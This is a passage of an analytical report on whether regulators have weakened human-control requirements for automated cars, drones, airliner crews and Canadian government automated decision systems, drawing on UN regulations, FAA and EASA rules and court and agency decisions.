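The most important boundary is between Level 2 and Level 3. In the 2014 version of the levels, summarised in SAE International's *Automated driving*, a human monitors the road up to Level 2 and the system monitors it from Level 3. SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) includes a newer chart, which says people using Level 2 features are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". The boundary therefore depends on who has to watch the road, even when the system is steering. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) explains that the levels are descriptive rather than normative. They classify systems by what they do, and legislators decide which ones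 to allow.

### A treaty that still requires a driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. Two amendments have relaxed these duties but left both in the treaty.

Under Article 8(5bis), in force since March 2016, a system that influences how a car drives counts as compatible with the duty of control if it meets UN technical rules, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. Article 34bis took effect on 14 July 2022, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*, 2021). The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2021) describes the article as "deeming" the requirement for a driver satisfied if an automated system meets certain conditions. A car with no one in the driver's seat can therefore comply, although the convention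 still requires a driver.

This moved the boundary by changing a definition, as the bank did when it decided that a temporary hold doesn't count as a block. Neither article sets a safety standard of its own. Article 8(5bis) relies mainly on UN vehicle regulations, and Article 34bis leaves much to national law. Relying on outside rules made later steps easier, much as a gun register makes confiscation easier in Volokh's example. Once Article 8(5bis) was in force, loosening a UN regulation also loosened what was allowed under the treaty, so delegates didn't have to amend the treaty again.

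A German law of June 2017 let drivers of Level 3 cars turn away from the road while an automated system drove. They had to stay alert enough to take over promptly if the system signalled them to or obviously couldn't handle the situation. The transport ministry had to evaluate the law after 2019. But Germany approved its first Level 3 car only in December 2021, so an evaluation on that schedule couldn't include evidence from ordinary use.

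By then parliament had already gone further, with a law of July 2021 that allowed driverless Level 4 vehicles in approved areas. It requires a "technical supervisor" who can switch a vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but doesn't have to watch it constantly. Everyday experience with Level 3 cars can't have led to this law, because Germans had no such experience. Competition between car-making countries may explain both laws at least as well as a slippery slope does.

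### From 60 to 130 km/h

UN vehicle regulations come from a forum at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where government delegates vote on texts prepared by a working party. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, was the first binding international rule for Level 3. It dates from 24 June 2020 and came into force on 22 January 2021, according to the treaty record of the United Nations (2020). At first it allowed cars to drive themselves only at up to 60 km/h on roads that keep out pedestrians and separate oncoming traffic, which in practice meant in motorway traffic jams.

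In September 2020, four months before the regulation took effect, Germany proposed raising the speed limit to 130 km/h and adding lane changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020), a page on a website that reproduces UN session reports, lists 11 delegations as "rather supportive". No cars had yet been approved under the regulation, so the delegations can't have based their support on experience with approved cars.

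Delegates extended the regulation to trucks, buses and coaches in November 2021, according to Future Transport News' *UN regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h*. The higher limit and lane changes came into force on 4 January 2023 (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) has the full amendment history). Driving Vision News reports that the change built on "experience in various countries", but that experience was limited at the time of the vote in June 2022. Honda had leased 100 Level 3 cars in Japan from 2021, and Mercedes-Benz had started selling its system in Germany in May 2022. Both systems worked only in slow traffic.

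That is weak evidence about driving at motorway speeds. A car at 130 km/h has 4.7 times the kinetic energy it has at 60 km/h. If the driver takes ten seconds to respond to a request to take over, the car travels 361 metres at 130 km/h, compared with 167 metres at 60 km/h.

This step looks more like part of a staged plan, in which a cautious first version gave delegates a text they could amend. Tolerance for small changes doesn't explain it, since nobody could overlook a limit that more than doubled. The amendment also left the boundary between Level 2 and Level 3 unchanged, because the system still had to do all the driving, only on more journeys. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) describes a later proposal that went in the other direction and would limit lane changes to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles.

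### Hands off at Level 2

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance, which it explicitly places at Level 2. Its introduction explains that assistance never replaces the driver and that only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage from driving.

The regulation divides manoeuvres such as lane changes into those the driver commands, those the system proposes and the driver confirms, and those the system initiates. If a single lane change counts as the action, a driver who must confirm it is in the loop. When the system initiates the lane change, the driver is on the loop, because the car gives notice and then changes lanes unless the driver intervenes.

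The rules for both hands and manoeuvres have loosened in two steps.

| Version | Hands | Manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| Original, in force September 2024 | Warning after 5 seconds off the wheel, or 10 if the driver is watching the road | The driver commands or confirms them |
| 01 series, in force September 2025 | The car may skip the warning on motorways | The system may also initiate them on motorways |
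| 02 series, adopted June 2026 | As before | The system may also initiate them with the driver's hands off on motorways, and with hands on elsewhere |

GlobalAutoRegs summarises the first set of amendments in *UN R171* (2024) and records the adoption of the second in *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

The original text already let the car delay the hands-on warning by up to five seconds if a camera confirmed that the driver was looking at the road. It therefore briefly accepted watching the road as a substitute for holding the wheel. The 2025 amendments apply the same reasoning on motorways without the five-second limit. Because the reason for the small exception also supported the larger one, this change fits Rizzo and Whitman's account, in which arguments create the slippery slope, better than it fits an explanation based on inattention.

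The reasoning may be sound, since a driver with free hands who watches the road is probably safer than one who holds the wheel and reads messages. But the camera can only check where the driver is looking. The drafters acknowledged that monitoring systems could not directly assess "cognitive disengagement", and that drivers supervise less as a system gets better. So the improvements that make hands-off driving possible may also worsen supervision, for the reasons Bainbridge gave about industrial plants.

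The time limits also allow risky delays. Under the original text, a driver who looks away at 130 km/h can travel about 180 metres before the first required warning. If the driver ignores every warning, the car may travel about 650 metres before it has to begin its emergency response.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, opposed the latest amendments. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), its automation specialist Frank Mütze says the amendments create "a grey zone" between assistance and automation while the driver remains fully responsible. This suits manufacturers, because customers get something that feels like Level 3 but remain responsible for the driving.

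### "Was there evidence?"

In January 2026, China's delegate asked the working party whether it had evidence that earlier versions of Regulation 171 were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before amending them again. Norway asked a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies in previous versions. The working party's chair said that regulations were expected to improve safety and that data would be welcome.

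The task force chair's reply explains why the amendments exist but doesn't answer the question of how anyone knew that drivers had coped with the previous ones. The 01 series had been in force for only four months, so there had been little time to find out. Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring in the draft but had reservations about the rest. The working party adopted the draft despite Norway's warning that assistance might come "too close" to automated driving.

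Norway had raised the issue much earlier, in an October 2023 paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171*. In it, Norway's roads authority asked how much automation is safe at Level 2. In January 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK asked to hear about experience with systems already in use. The task force did have some research, including a Japanese study of malfunctions during hands-off driving, listed by GlobalAutoRegs under May 2024. It could also look to the United States, where General Motors had sold a hands-free Level 2 system since 2017.

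Regulators can reasonably defend writing rules before the evidence is in. If a car needs approval before sale, waiting for evidence from ordinary use may mean waiting forever. The Star's *UN* (2024) quotes François Guichard, the working party's secretary, as saying that settling the rules first was in line with earlier advances such as electric vehicles. But this argument works best for the first version of the rules, because regulators writing a third can check how the first two turned out.

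The changes did not surprise insiders. Three years before Regulation 171 took effect, Bocharov's (2021) slides on UN vehicle rules listed industry requests for hands-off systems and system-initiated manoeuvres. The regulation's original text had empty paragraphs marked "Reserved for hands-off requirements". Delegates also tried to prevent anyone from treating such gaps as permission. GlobalAutoRegs (2025) records a 41–0 vote to remove potentially misleading references to system-initiated manoeuvres.

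The definition of a motorway is the next boundary under pressure. An April 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let cars skip hands-on warnings on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. According to its *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's expert called the concept incompatible with Chinese road categories, and Norway's asked what safety benefit it had. The working party sent an amended version to a vote in November. If delegates judge each new kind of road by its resemblance to the last, the meaning of "highway" could broaden as that of "unusually high" did for Corner's students.

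### What Tesla called its cars

A Level 2 system is safe only if the driver knows that it is Level 2. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023 over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. The DMV argued that Tesla's advertisements described trips that needed no action from the person in the driver's seat, but that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles.

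An administrative law judge agreed that "Autopilot" was misleading. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the finding that Tesla's names followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, the DMV accepted the findings in December 2025 but softened the penalty, putting the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the name.

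Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and added "supervised" to "Full Self-Driving", so the DMV suspended neither licence, according to Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026). The regulator upheld the distinction between Level 2 driver assistance and self-driving, though it took more than two years. Regulation 171 similarly forbids manufacturers to mislead customers about a system's level of automation.

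Regulators can police a system's name more easily than a driver's attention. In 2024 Tesla began to monitor drivers mainly with a camera in the cabin, instead of regular prompts to touch the wheel. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the latest software would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although most US states ban texting at the wheel. Both changes could reduce the driver's role without moving the car out of Level 2 or making its label inaccurate. No US federal standard sets how soon a Level 2 car must warn an inattentive driver, but Regulation 171 does, so a manufacturer covered by it can't simply lengthen the delay in a software update.

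Popa (2026) reports in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* that the EU has gone further and now requires a camera that watches the driver. This requirement tightens supervision, while the hands-off rules loosen it.

### Cars without a driver

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. They require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also have audited safety management, record data and monitor their cars after sale, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Delegates also amended about 90 other regulations to work for cars without traditional controls. The new rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring than on tests with a pass mark, as GlobalAutoRegs notes. This suits software that meets a wide variety of situations,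 but it relies heavily on the authorities reading the safety case critically.

US federal rules are moving the same way. In June 2026, the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. In July, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said the agency would "absolutely" consider doing the same for steering wheels (Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels*, 2026).

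Removing the steering wheel and pedals from a driverless car makes it harder to return to human driving later, even though they are of little use while nobody drives it. If a regulator bars driverless operation on some roads, a human can still drive the car there as long as it has these controls. Without them, the owner has to keep the car off those roads or rebuild it.

The federal government is also adding requirements. In July, NHTSA was developing rules on how driverless cars behave in traffic, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that NHTSA urged developers to stop their cars from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances.

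### California takes back the freeways

The clearest reversal came in November 2026, when the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, for testing as well as for passengers. On 5 November, three of the cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reports that similar incidents had occurred in May. The ban took effect on 11 November and stays until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

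Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that, according to the DMV, earlier corrective actions and restrictions had not been enough. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets, the second freeway halt of the year. Its cars kept running on ordinary streets.

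Waymo also has the best evidence that giving up human control can be justified. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If the comparison is fair, requiring a human driver in those cars would probably have meant more injuries.

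The bar is compatible with these figures. The incidents on Highway 101 involved no collisions or injuries, so the injury-crash figures don't include them, but a car that drives into a work zone could kill someone. The figures are also less informative about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had only about three in 270 million miles, too few for a firm comparison.

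Waymo's safety figures don't support hands-off driving at Level 2, because a Level 2 car relies on its driver to notice mistakes and Waymo's cars don't rely on a passenger for that. The best safety data in this field come from a tier with no driver, but the UN has also been loosening the rules for the tier where a driver must supervise.

### The test applied to road rules

Both the UN texts and the Vienna Convention have moved towards less human control. At Level 2 this is mainly boundary change, because delegates kept the definition of the driver's role but dropped requirements that went with it. If cars give fewer hands-on warnings and initiate more manoeuvres, drivers may also do less of that role in practice, but we would need data on their attention to establish this.

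Regulators probably would not have rejected today's rules had they been proposed at the start. The delegates who wrote Regulation 171 left labelled spaces for hands-off driving, which suggests they meant to address it later. Norway's reservations come closest to a contemporary objection, but they concern safety, so good data could resolve them. The drafters of the Vienna Convention might well have rejected an empty driver's seat in 1968. But they had no automated driver to compare with a human one, so we could infer little from that about how they would judge Waymo's record.

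The move from a five-second exception to hands-off driving is the strongest candidate for a slippery slope, since the same argument supports both. But industry wanted hands-off systems before the exception existed and might have got them without it. The increase to 130 km/h and Germany's law on driverless vehicles look more like steps their supporters had wanted from early on.

The evidence for 130 km/h and for each revision of Regulation 171 was thin. The evidence for Waymo's driving is much better in general, but not for its driving in freeway work zones, and California acted on that difference.

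Regulators have tightened rules for driverless cars that they had loosened, and California has enforced the distinction between driver assistance and self-driving in product names. But the UN has not restored any hands-on requirement it dropped. Regulation 171 makes manufacturers report serious crashes to the authorities, but ETSC notes that the EU has no central agency to investigate them. If hands-off driving is dangerous, European regulators may take longer to notice than California took to notice a problem with three cars in a construction zone.

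## Have aviation rules on pilots and drones held?

Aviation regulators have loosened the limits on small drones but kept the requirement for two pilots in an airliner. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires drone pilots to keep their aircraft in sight and fly one at a time. But it has granted thousands of exceptions to its drone rules, and it has proposed letting one person oversee several drones that nobody on the ground can see. A 2025 study for Europe's aviation regulator found that nothing yet adequately replaces an airliner's second pilot. The two-pilot requirement is itself the result of earlier loosening, because airliners once flew with as many as five people in the cockpit.

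### One pilot, one drone, in sight

Part 107, the FAA's rule for commercial drones under 55 pounds (25 kg), took effect in August 2016. It requires the pilot to see the drone and to fly only one at a time. A pilot who can see the drone can notice an approaching helicopter and take over, though sight alone doesn't put a human in the loop, because the drone may be following a programmed route. Flying only one drone keeps the pilot's attention undivided.

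Operators can ask the FAA to waive either requirement, according to the agency's *Part 107 Waivers*. A waiver excuses one operator under stated conditions, and the operator has to make the case that the flights will be safe.

McNabb (2016), in *The FAA Has a Waiver Problem*, reports that by October 2016 the FAA had received 912 waiver requests and granted 23. Only 36 others had failed or been withdrawn, so the number granted was low mainly because most applicants were still waiting. *Drone Pilots Eager to Fly Beyond the Restrictions of Part 107* describes an analysis by the trade association AUVSI of 1,960 waiver documents from roughly the first two years. Of these, 1,800 allowed flights at night, 41 allowed one pilot to fly several drones, and 23 allowed flights out of sight. By April 2020 the FAA had granted more than 4,000 waivers (DroneDJ, *FAA has granted over 4,000 Part 107 waivers,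 most for night flights*, 2020).

In January 2021 the FAA published an amendment that let operators routinely fly drones at night without a waiver, and it cancelled the night waivers that May, according to the agency's *Part 107 Waivers Issued*. Operators still need a waiver to fly at night without an anti-collision light.

Flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) took longer to become common. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) cites an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, which found that approvals for such flights rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. These approvals may include permissions outside Part 107, so they aren't comparable with the earlier 23, but they grew about 22-fold in three years. This was migration, because operators moved to a looser tier through exceptions while Part 107 still generally required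 pilots to keep their drones in sight.

### Did the waivers produce evidence?

Waivers are a sensible way to learn about a risk, provided somebody counts what goes wrong. The regulator lets a few operators try something under supervision and changes the rule if the results are good. But a waiver is only a permission, so the total of 1,800 night waivers doesn't show how many night flights took place or how many ended badly.

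For years the FAA was poorly equipped to find out whether its drone rules had held. According to an early audit quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the agency lacked "a robust data reporting and tracking system" for drones. Many waiver applicants also gave it little information, and the FAA's *Waiver Trend Analysis* criticises applications that were two sentences long or shorter. Another audit, covered by HSToday, found that problems with planning and data requirements had hindered a drone test programme that ran from 2017 to 2020.

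The next programme, BEYOND, did better. Its first phase recorded 70,563 flights by 2024, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. The US Department of Transportation says that more than 48,000 of them were beyond the pilot's sight and that the data informed the coming rule. But the 2025 audit recommended putting all data on such flights into a single searchable repository, according to Mary Scott Nabers' *FAA plots course to integrate advanced drone technology into air network*. By then the FAA had been granting waivers for almost nine years.

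Even a perfect record in BEYOND would have left a lot of uncertainty about the worst accidents. Suppose none of the 48,000 flights hit a crewed aircraft. By the calculation used earlier for the bank's software, the collision rate could still be as high as about 3 in 48,000, or one in 16,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million delivery flights a year would lead to more than 60 collisions. The true rate is probably far lower, but the flights alone couldn't establish that. The FAA can also rely on tests of the equipment that detects other aircraft.

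Waivers also made the next step easier. Companies that obtained them could build fleets, train staff and find customers, which gave them a reason to lobby for a general rule. The FAA had to process thousands of similar applications and could save that work by writing the usual conditions into a rule. This is Volokh's administration cost slope, and it could explain the night amendment as well as any safety data could.

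The waivers both lowered costs and produced evidence, but for flights out of sight they seem to have lowered costs more reliably. Their eventual goal was public, though. Congress told the FAA to integrate drones into the national airspace in 2012, four years before Part 107, and the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes "a phased, incremental approach" to that goal.

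### The proposed rule for drones out of sight

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would make drone flights beyond the pilot's sight routine. The table compares it with Part 107, based mainly on the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*.

| Subject | Part 107 | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the drone flies | Within the pilot's sight | Beyond anyone's sight |
| Drones per person | One | Several, if the FAA agrees case by case |
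| Who oversees the flight | A certified remote pilot | For larger operations, a "flight coordinator", who needs no pilot certificate |
| Maximum weight | Under 55 pounds | 1,320 pounds, including the load |
| Crewed aircraft nearby | The drone gives way to all of them | The drone gives way to those that broadcast their position, but some others must give way to the drone |
| Flight area | No special approval in most uncontrolled airspace | The FAA must approve each operator's area |
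| Reports to the FAA | Accidents above a set severity | Also flight hours, malfunctions and losses of control |

The flight coordinator would be on the loop, with a duty to watch the drones and intervene if necessary. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), coordinators would issue high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying the drones themselves. The flight school Pilot Institute says that one coordinator could monitor several drones at once. A coordinator with 20 drones in the air can give each an average of three seconds of attention a minute. That may be enough if the software raises an alarm whenever something goes wrong, but Bainbridge's warnings about supervising reliable machines apply here too. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that some experts find the draft inconsistent about how much oversight a supervisor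 should provide.

Some drone pilots think the proposal leaves them too little to do. In a piece published by DroneXL (2025), they ask the FAA to add a "human in the loop" category, in which a certified pilot flies the drone manually or on a simple programmed route. Pilots can now seek a Part 107 waiver to fly this way out of sight, but DLA Piper notes that the FAA would stop granting new ones. The proposal would therefore permit looser human control of out-of-sight flights while closing the usual route to flying them with tighter control.

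The reporting duties are an improvement. If operators report both their failures and flight hours, the FAA can calculate failure rates, which it can't do from waivers.

Pilots of crewed aircraft object mainly to the proposed change in who gives way. In some cases, the pilot of a small plane that doesn't broadcast its position would have to yield to a drone that the pilot may not be able to see. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) and a group representing private pilots fear that the proposal would increase the risk to crewed aircraft, according to Daleo, who covers drones for *FLYING* magazine. The FAA took further comments on this point in January 2026.

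*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version of the drone rule had been under White House review since 10 July and had not been published by 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress. Its text may differ from the proposal. Until it takes effect, operators need a waiver or exemption to fly drones out of sight. Industry officials already call the rule a starting point, according to Aviation Week's *Waypoint*.

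### From five people in the cockpit to two

A long-haul airliner of the late 1940s might have had two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios made the radio operator unnecessary, and navigation computers later replaced the navigator. The flight engineer, who managed the engines and other systems, lasted longer. US rules at first required one on airliners above 80,000 pounds. In the mid-1960s the FAA replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload, and airlines began to fly jets such as the DC-9 with only two pilots.

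The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, wanted a third crew member on the next generation of jets. In 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the dispute. It concluded that two pilots could fly the new aircraft safely and that safety did not justify adding a third person. The union had agreed to accept the result, and flight engineers gradually disappeared from new airliners.

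The task force had good evidence to consult, even though the crew cuts might look like gradual erosion, with each cut making the next seem normal. By 1981, jets with two pilots had been flying alongside jets with three-person crews for about fifteen years, so the task force could check whether the smaller crews had more accidents. Computers had also taken over much of the monitoring done by the flight engineer, whose job was being removed.

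No large airliner carries passengers with a single pilot, so there is no record to compare with that of two-pilot crews. Automating the first pilot's tasks also doesn't make the second pilot redundant, because the second is there partly to catch the first's mistakes and to take over if the first collapses.

### One pilot awake, one asleep

European rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner and of any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, and have described this as a possible step towards a single pilot for the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether either arrangement could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

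*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents findings on the cruise proposal. In the title, "eMCO" means a one-pilot cruise and "SiPO" a one-pilot flight. The researchers reviewed earlier work, surveyed and interviewed people in the industry, and ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. They then compared a lone pilot with a normal crew in several scenarios.

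The clearest difference was in detecting that a pilot had fallen ill. An earlier simulation suggested that a colleague notices in about 90 seconds on average. Cameras and heart monitors were slower and less accurate, especially if the pilot was confused but still conscious.

People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after they wake, so waking the other pilot doesn't immediately restore a crew of two. One remedy is to make the woken pilot wait before taking part in decisions, but most pilots in one simulator experiment found this hard to do, and several called a fixed waiting time unrealistic. The other experiment found no effect of sleepiness on how crews performed, but it had few participants.

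Rutten and colleagues also found no replacement for the checks that pilots make on each other's work. Toilet breaks were another problem, because the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for 120 to 150 minutes, and healthy pilots go on average a little over two hours between breaks.

The researchers concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for one-pilot cruising, but they had not shown that it is dangerous. For several scenarios, manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems that would help a lone pilot, so the researchers couldn't estimate how well those systems would work. The missing evidence counted against the change because its supporters had to demonstrate equal safety.

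The study's baseline, ordinary two-pilot flying, also mattered. Airliner pilots may already take "controlled rest", a nap of up to 45 minutes followed by 20 minutes to wake up, while the other pilot flies, but the study treated this as an occasional exception. A regulator who compared a two-hour sleep only with that nap might have found the step small.

### Where the airliner dispute stands

EASA accepted the conclusion and changed its plans to concentrate on a "smart cockpit", with systems that reduce workload and monitor the pilots' alertness. It will first gather data on these systems in normal flights with two pilots. This is safer than collecting evidence under a waiver, because the second pilot is still there if the system fails. It could also make a later move to single-pilot flights cheaper for airlines that already own the equipment.

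Supporters haven't given up. The trade site AFM.aero (2025) expected Airbus to continue its research, and attributed EASA's pause partly to union opposition. FLYER reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers the idea only temporarily stalled. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes how EASA is also moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation.

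On 6 December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign to keep two people at the controls. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* says that some airlines back the manufacturers' proposals and calls the plan "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". ITF's campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*, makes an explicit slippery slope argument: "Today the cockpit. Tomorrow the cabin, the ramp, the tower."

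The savings are less obvious than this makes them seem. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless the limits on pilots' working hours changed. Airlines could save money if regulators then raised those limits, so an airline that gained little from the first change would have a reason to ask for the second. This mechanism is more specific than the federation's slogan, which leaves unclear how a decision about pilots would lead to fewer air traffic controllers.

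### An exemption that lasted forty years

In one American case, the regulator loosened a crew rule before collecting the evidence. Some older Cessna Citations, which are small business jets, need two pilots, but in 1984 the FAA began to let certain pilots fly them alone. According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), the agency answered safety concerns by saying that no data showed a loss of safety, and it hoped the exemption would produce data for a general rule.

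A thorough review of compliance began only in 2024. The FAA found incomplete records, flight training in a type of training device that the exemption conditions didn't allow, and improper checks, some with falsified records. As a result, 13 of the 14 exemption holders in one category lost their exemption or failed to get it extended. In September 2026, the FAA announced that it would end the exemptions altogether.

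The notice says that these jets had about twice the accident rate of other Citation models when both were flown by one pilot. This comparison can't isolate the effect of removing a pilot, because the aircraft differ and the FAA calculated the rate per aircraft, without adjusting for hours flown. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports a more relevant comparison by the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, who said at an industry conference that the accident record was more than twice that of two-pilot flights.

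Industry groups replied that the FAA was punishing pilots who had followed the conditions along with those who hadn't, and Bedford agreed to keep talking. Still, the burden of proof had shifted since 1984, when a lack of evidence of harm was enough to grant the exemption. By 2026, failing to provide equal safety was enough to end it.

### Why the two rules went different ways

The burden of proof probably explains much of the difference between drones and airliners. Drone operators, too, have to show that their flights are safe when they apply for a waiver. But once Congress had set a deadline for a rule allowing flights beyond the operator's sight, the FAA could decide only how to allow them. EASA had no such order for airliners and could decide to wait.

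It also had a clear standard in two-pilot flying, which is familiar and very safe. Researchers can measure parts of what the second pilot does, such as noticing a sick colleague. Drone flights beyond the operator's sight had no long-established equivalent to be judged against. Regulators could compare them with delivery vans or helicopters, but the answer would depend heavily on which they chose.

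The possible harm also differs. An airliner may carry hundreds of paying passengers. A drone carries nobody, so the people at risk are in other aircraft or on the ground. Many of them don't know a drone is overhead, and they are hard to organise.

Pilots' unions are well organised, and they have expertise and jobs to protect. Their opposition may have helped preserve the two-pilot rule, but it can't be the whole explanation. ALPA also opposed removing the third crew member, and lost once the evidence favoured a crew of two. The Citation exemptions ended over the objections of the main industry groups, although only after four decades. There are too few cases to say how much each factor contributed.

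### The five questions

Drone practice has moved towards less human control, and the written rules will follow if the FAA adopts Part 108 as proposed. The makers of Part 107 probably would not have refused routine flights beyond the operator's sight, which fit a goal Congress had already set. They might have refused to let someone without a pilot certificate oversee a 1,320-pound drone, or to make some crewed aircraft give way to it, but that is a guess. The waivers plausibly explain the shift, since they created an industry that wanted a rule and a workload that the FAA wanted to shed. The safety evidence, at least in the flight data, was thin for a step of this size. The FAA has not withdrawn permission for night flying or reduced its approvals for flights out of sight, though the proposal would add reporting and record-keeping duties.

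**Airliners.** The number of pilots in large airliners has not fallen below two. A regulator in the 1940s would probably have refused a crew of two, but later equipment and accident records could resolve its objections. Crews could still shrink step by step, because the earlier cuts may make another seem natural and manufacturers openly describe one-pilot cruising as a possible step towards one-pilot flights. So far, the demand for evidence has prevented this. No regulator has brought back the flight engineer, but the record of two-pilot crews has given regulators no strong reason to. The Citation decision did return more control to humans, but it concerns private jets, and the FAA is still discussing whether some of their pilots may fly alone again.

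## Have limits on fully automated decisions about people been weakened?

Some of these limits have been weakened. The UK now allows most fully automated decisions about people, as long as the person affected can ask for human intervention afterwards. The EU postponed a human oversight requirement before it took effect, and the United States replaced its rules for federal agencies after a new president took office. Canada has kept its main limit since 2019 and extended it to more systems.

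These changes differ, though critics tend to call them all rollbacks. A delay postpones the start of a duty. A narrowing keeps the duty but applies it to fewer decisions or reduces what it requires, while a repeal removes it.

### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), in effect since April 2019, requires Canadian departments to grade a system by how much harm its decisions could do before using it to help decide who gets a benefit or a permit. There are four impact levels. Level I decisions have little or no effect on people's rights, health or finances, and Level IV decisions have very high and irreversible effects. The system may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

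That rule has the same wording in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as amended in April 2023. In November 2024 officials circulated a further draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which would make the human's job more demanding.

| Subject | 2021 version | 2023 version | 2024 draft |
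|---|---|---|---|
| Levels I and II | The system may decide alone | The same | The same, but people can override it |
| Levels III and IV | A human makes the final decision | The same | The human must also review the output for accuracy and be able to override it |
| Services covered | Services to the public | Also internal ones, such as hiring | The same |
| Record of human overrides | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | Required |
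| Watchdogs that report to Parliament | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
| Review of the directive | Every six months | Every two years | Every two years |

Before the directive's scope changed in 2023, a department could use software to screen job applicants without following it. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) also lists performance management and security screening among the services that the change brought under the directive.

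At least part of the 2024 draft took effect. The draft contained a duty, absent from the 2023 version, to approve each assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in October 2025, describes this duty and says that human involvement still increases with the impact level. According to *SCITUS* (2026), existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the directive.

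The draft did loosen some requirements, including by dropping the duty to publish the source code of government-built systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) explains that no other government software was still subject to such a duty. Dropping it reduces what outsiders can check but doesn't change who makes the decisions.

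The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive covers software that only gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, so a department can't avoid the directive by adding a human to the decision. National security systems are exempt, and so is the Canada Revenue Agency, because of its founding law. Software from before April 2020 is also exempt until a department significantly modifies it.

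### Do departments grade their systems low?

Because the human-decision rule starts at Level III, a department can avoid it by getting a Level II score. Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and Level III begins at 51% of the maximum.

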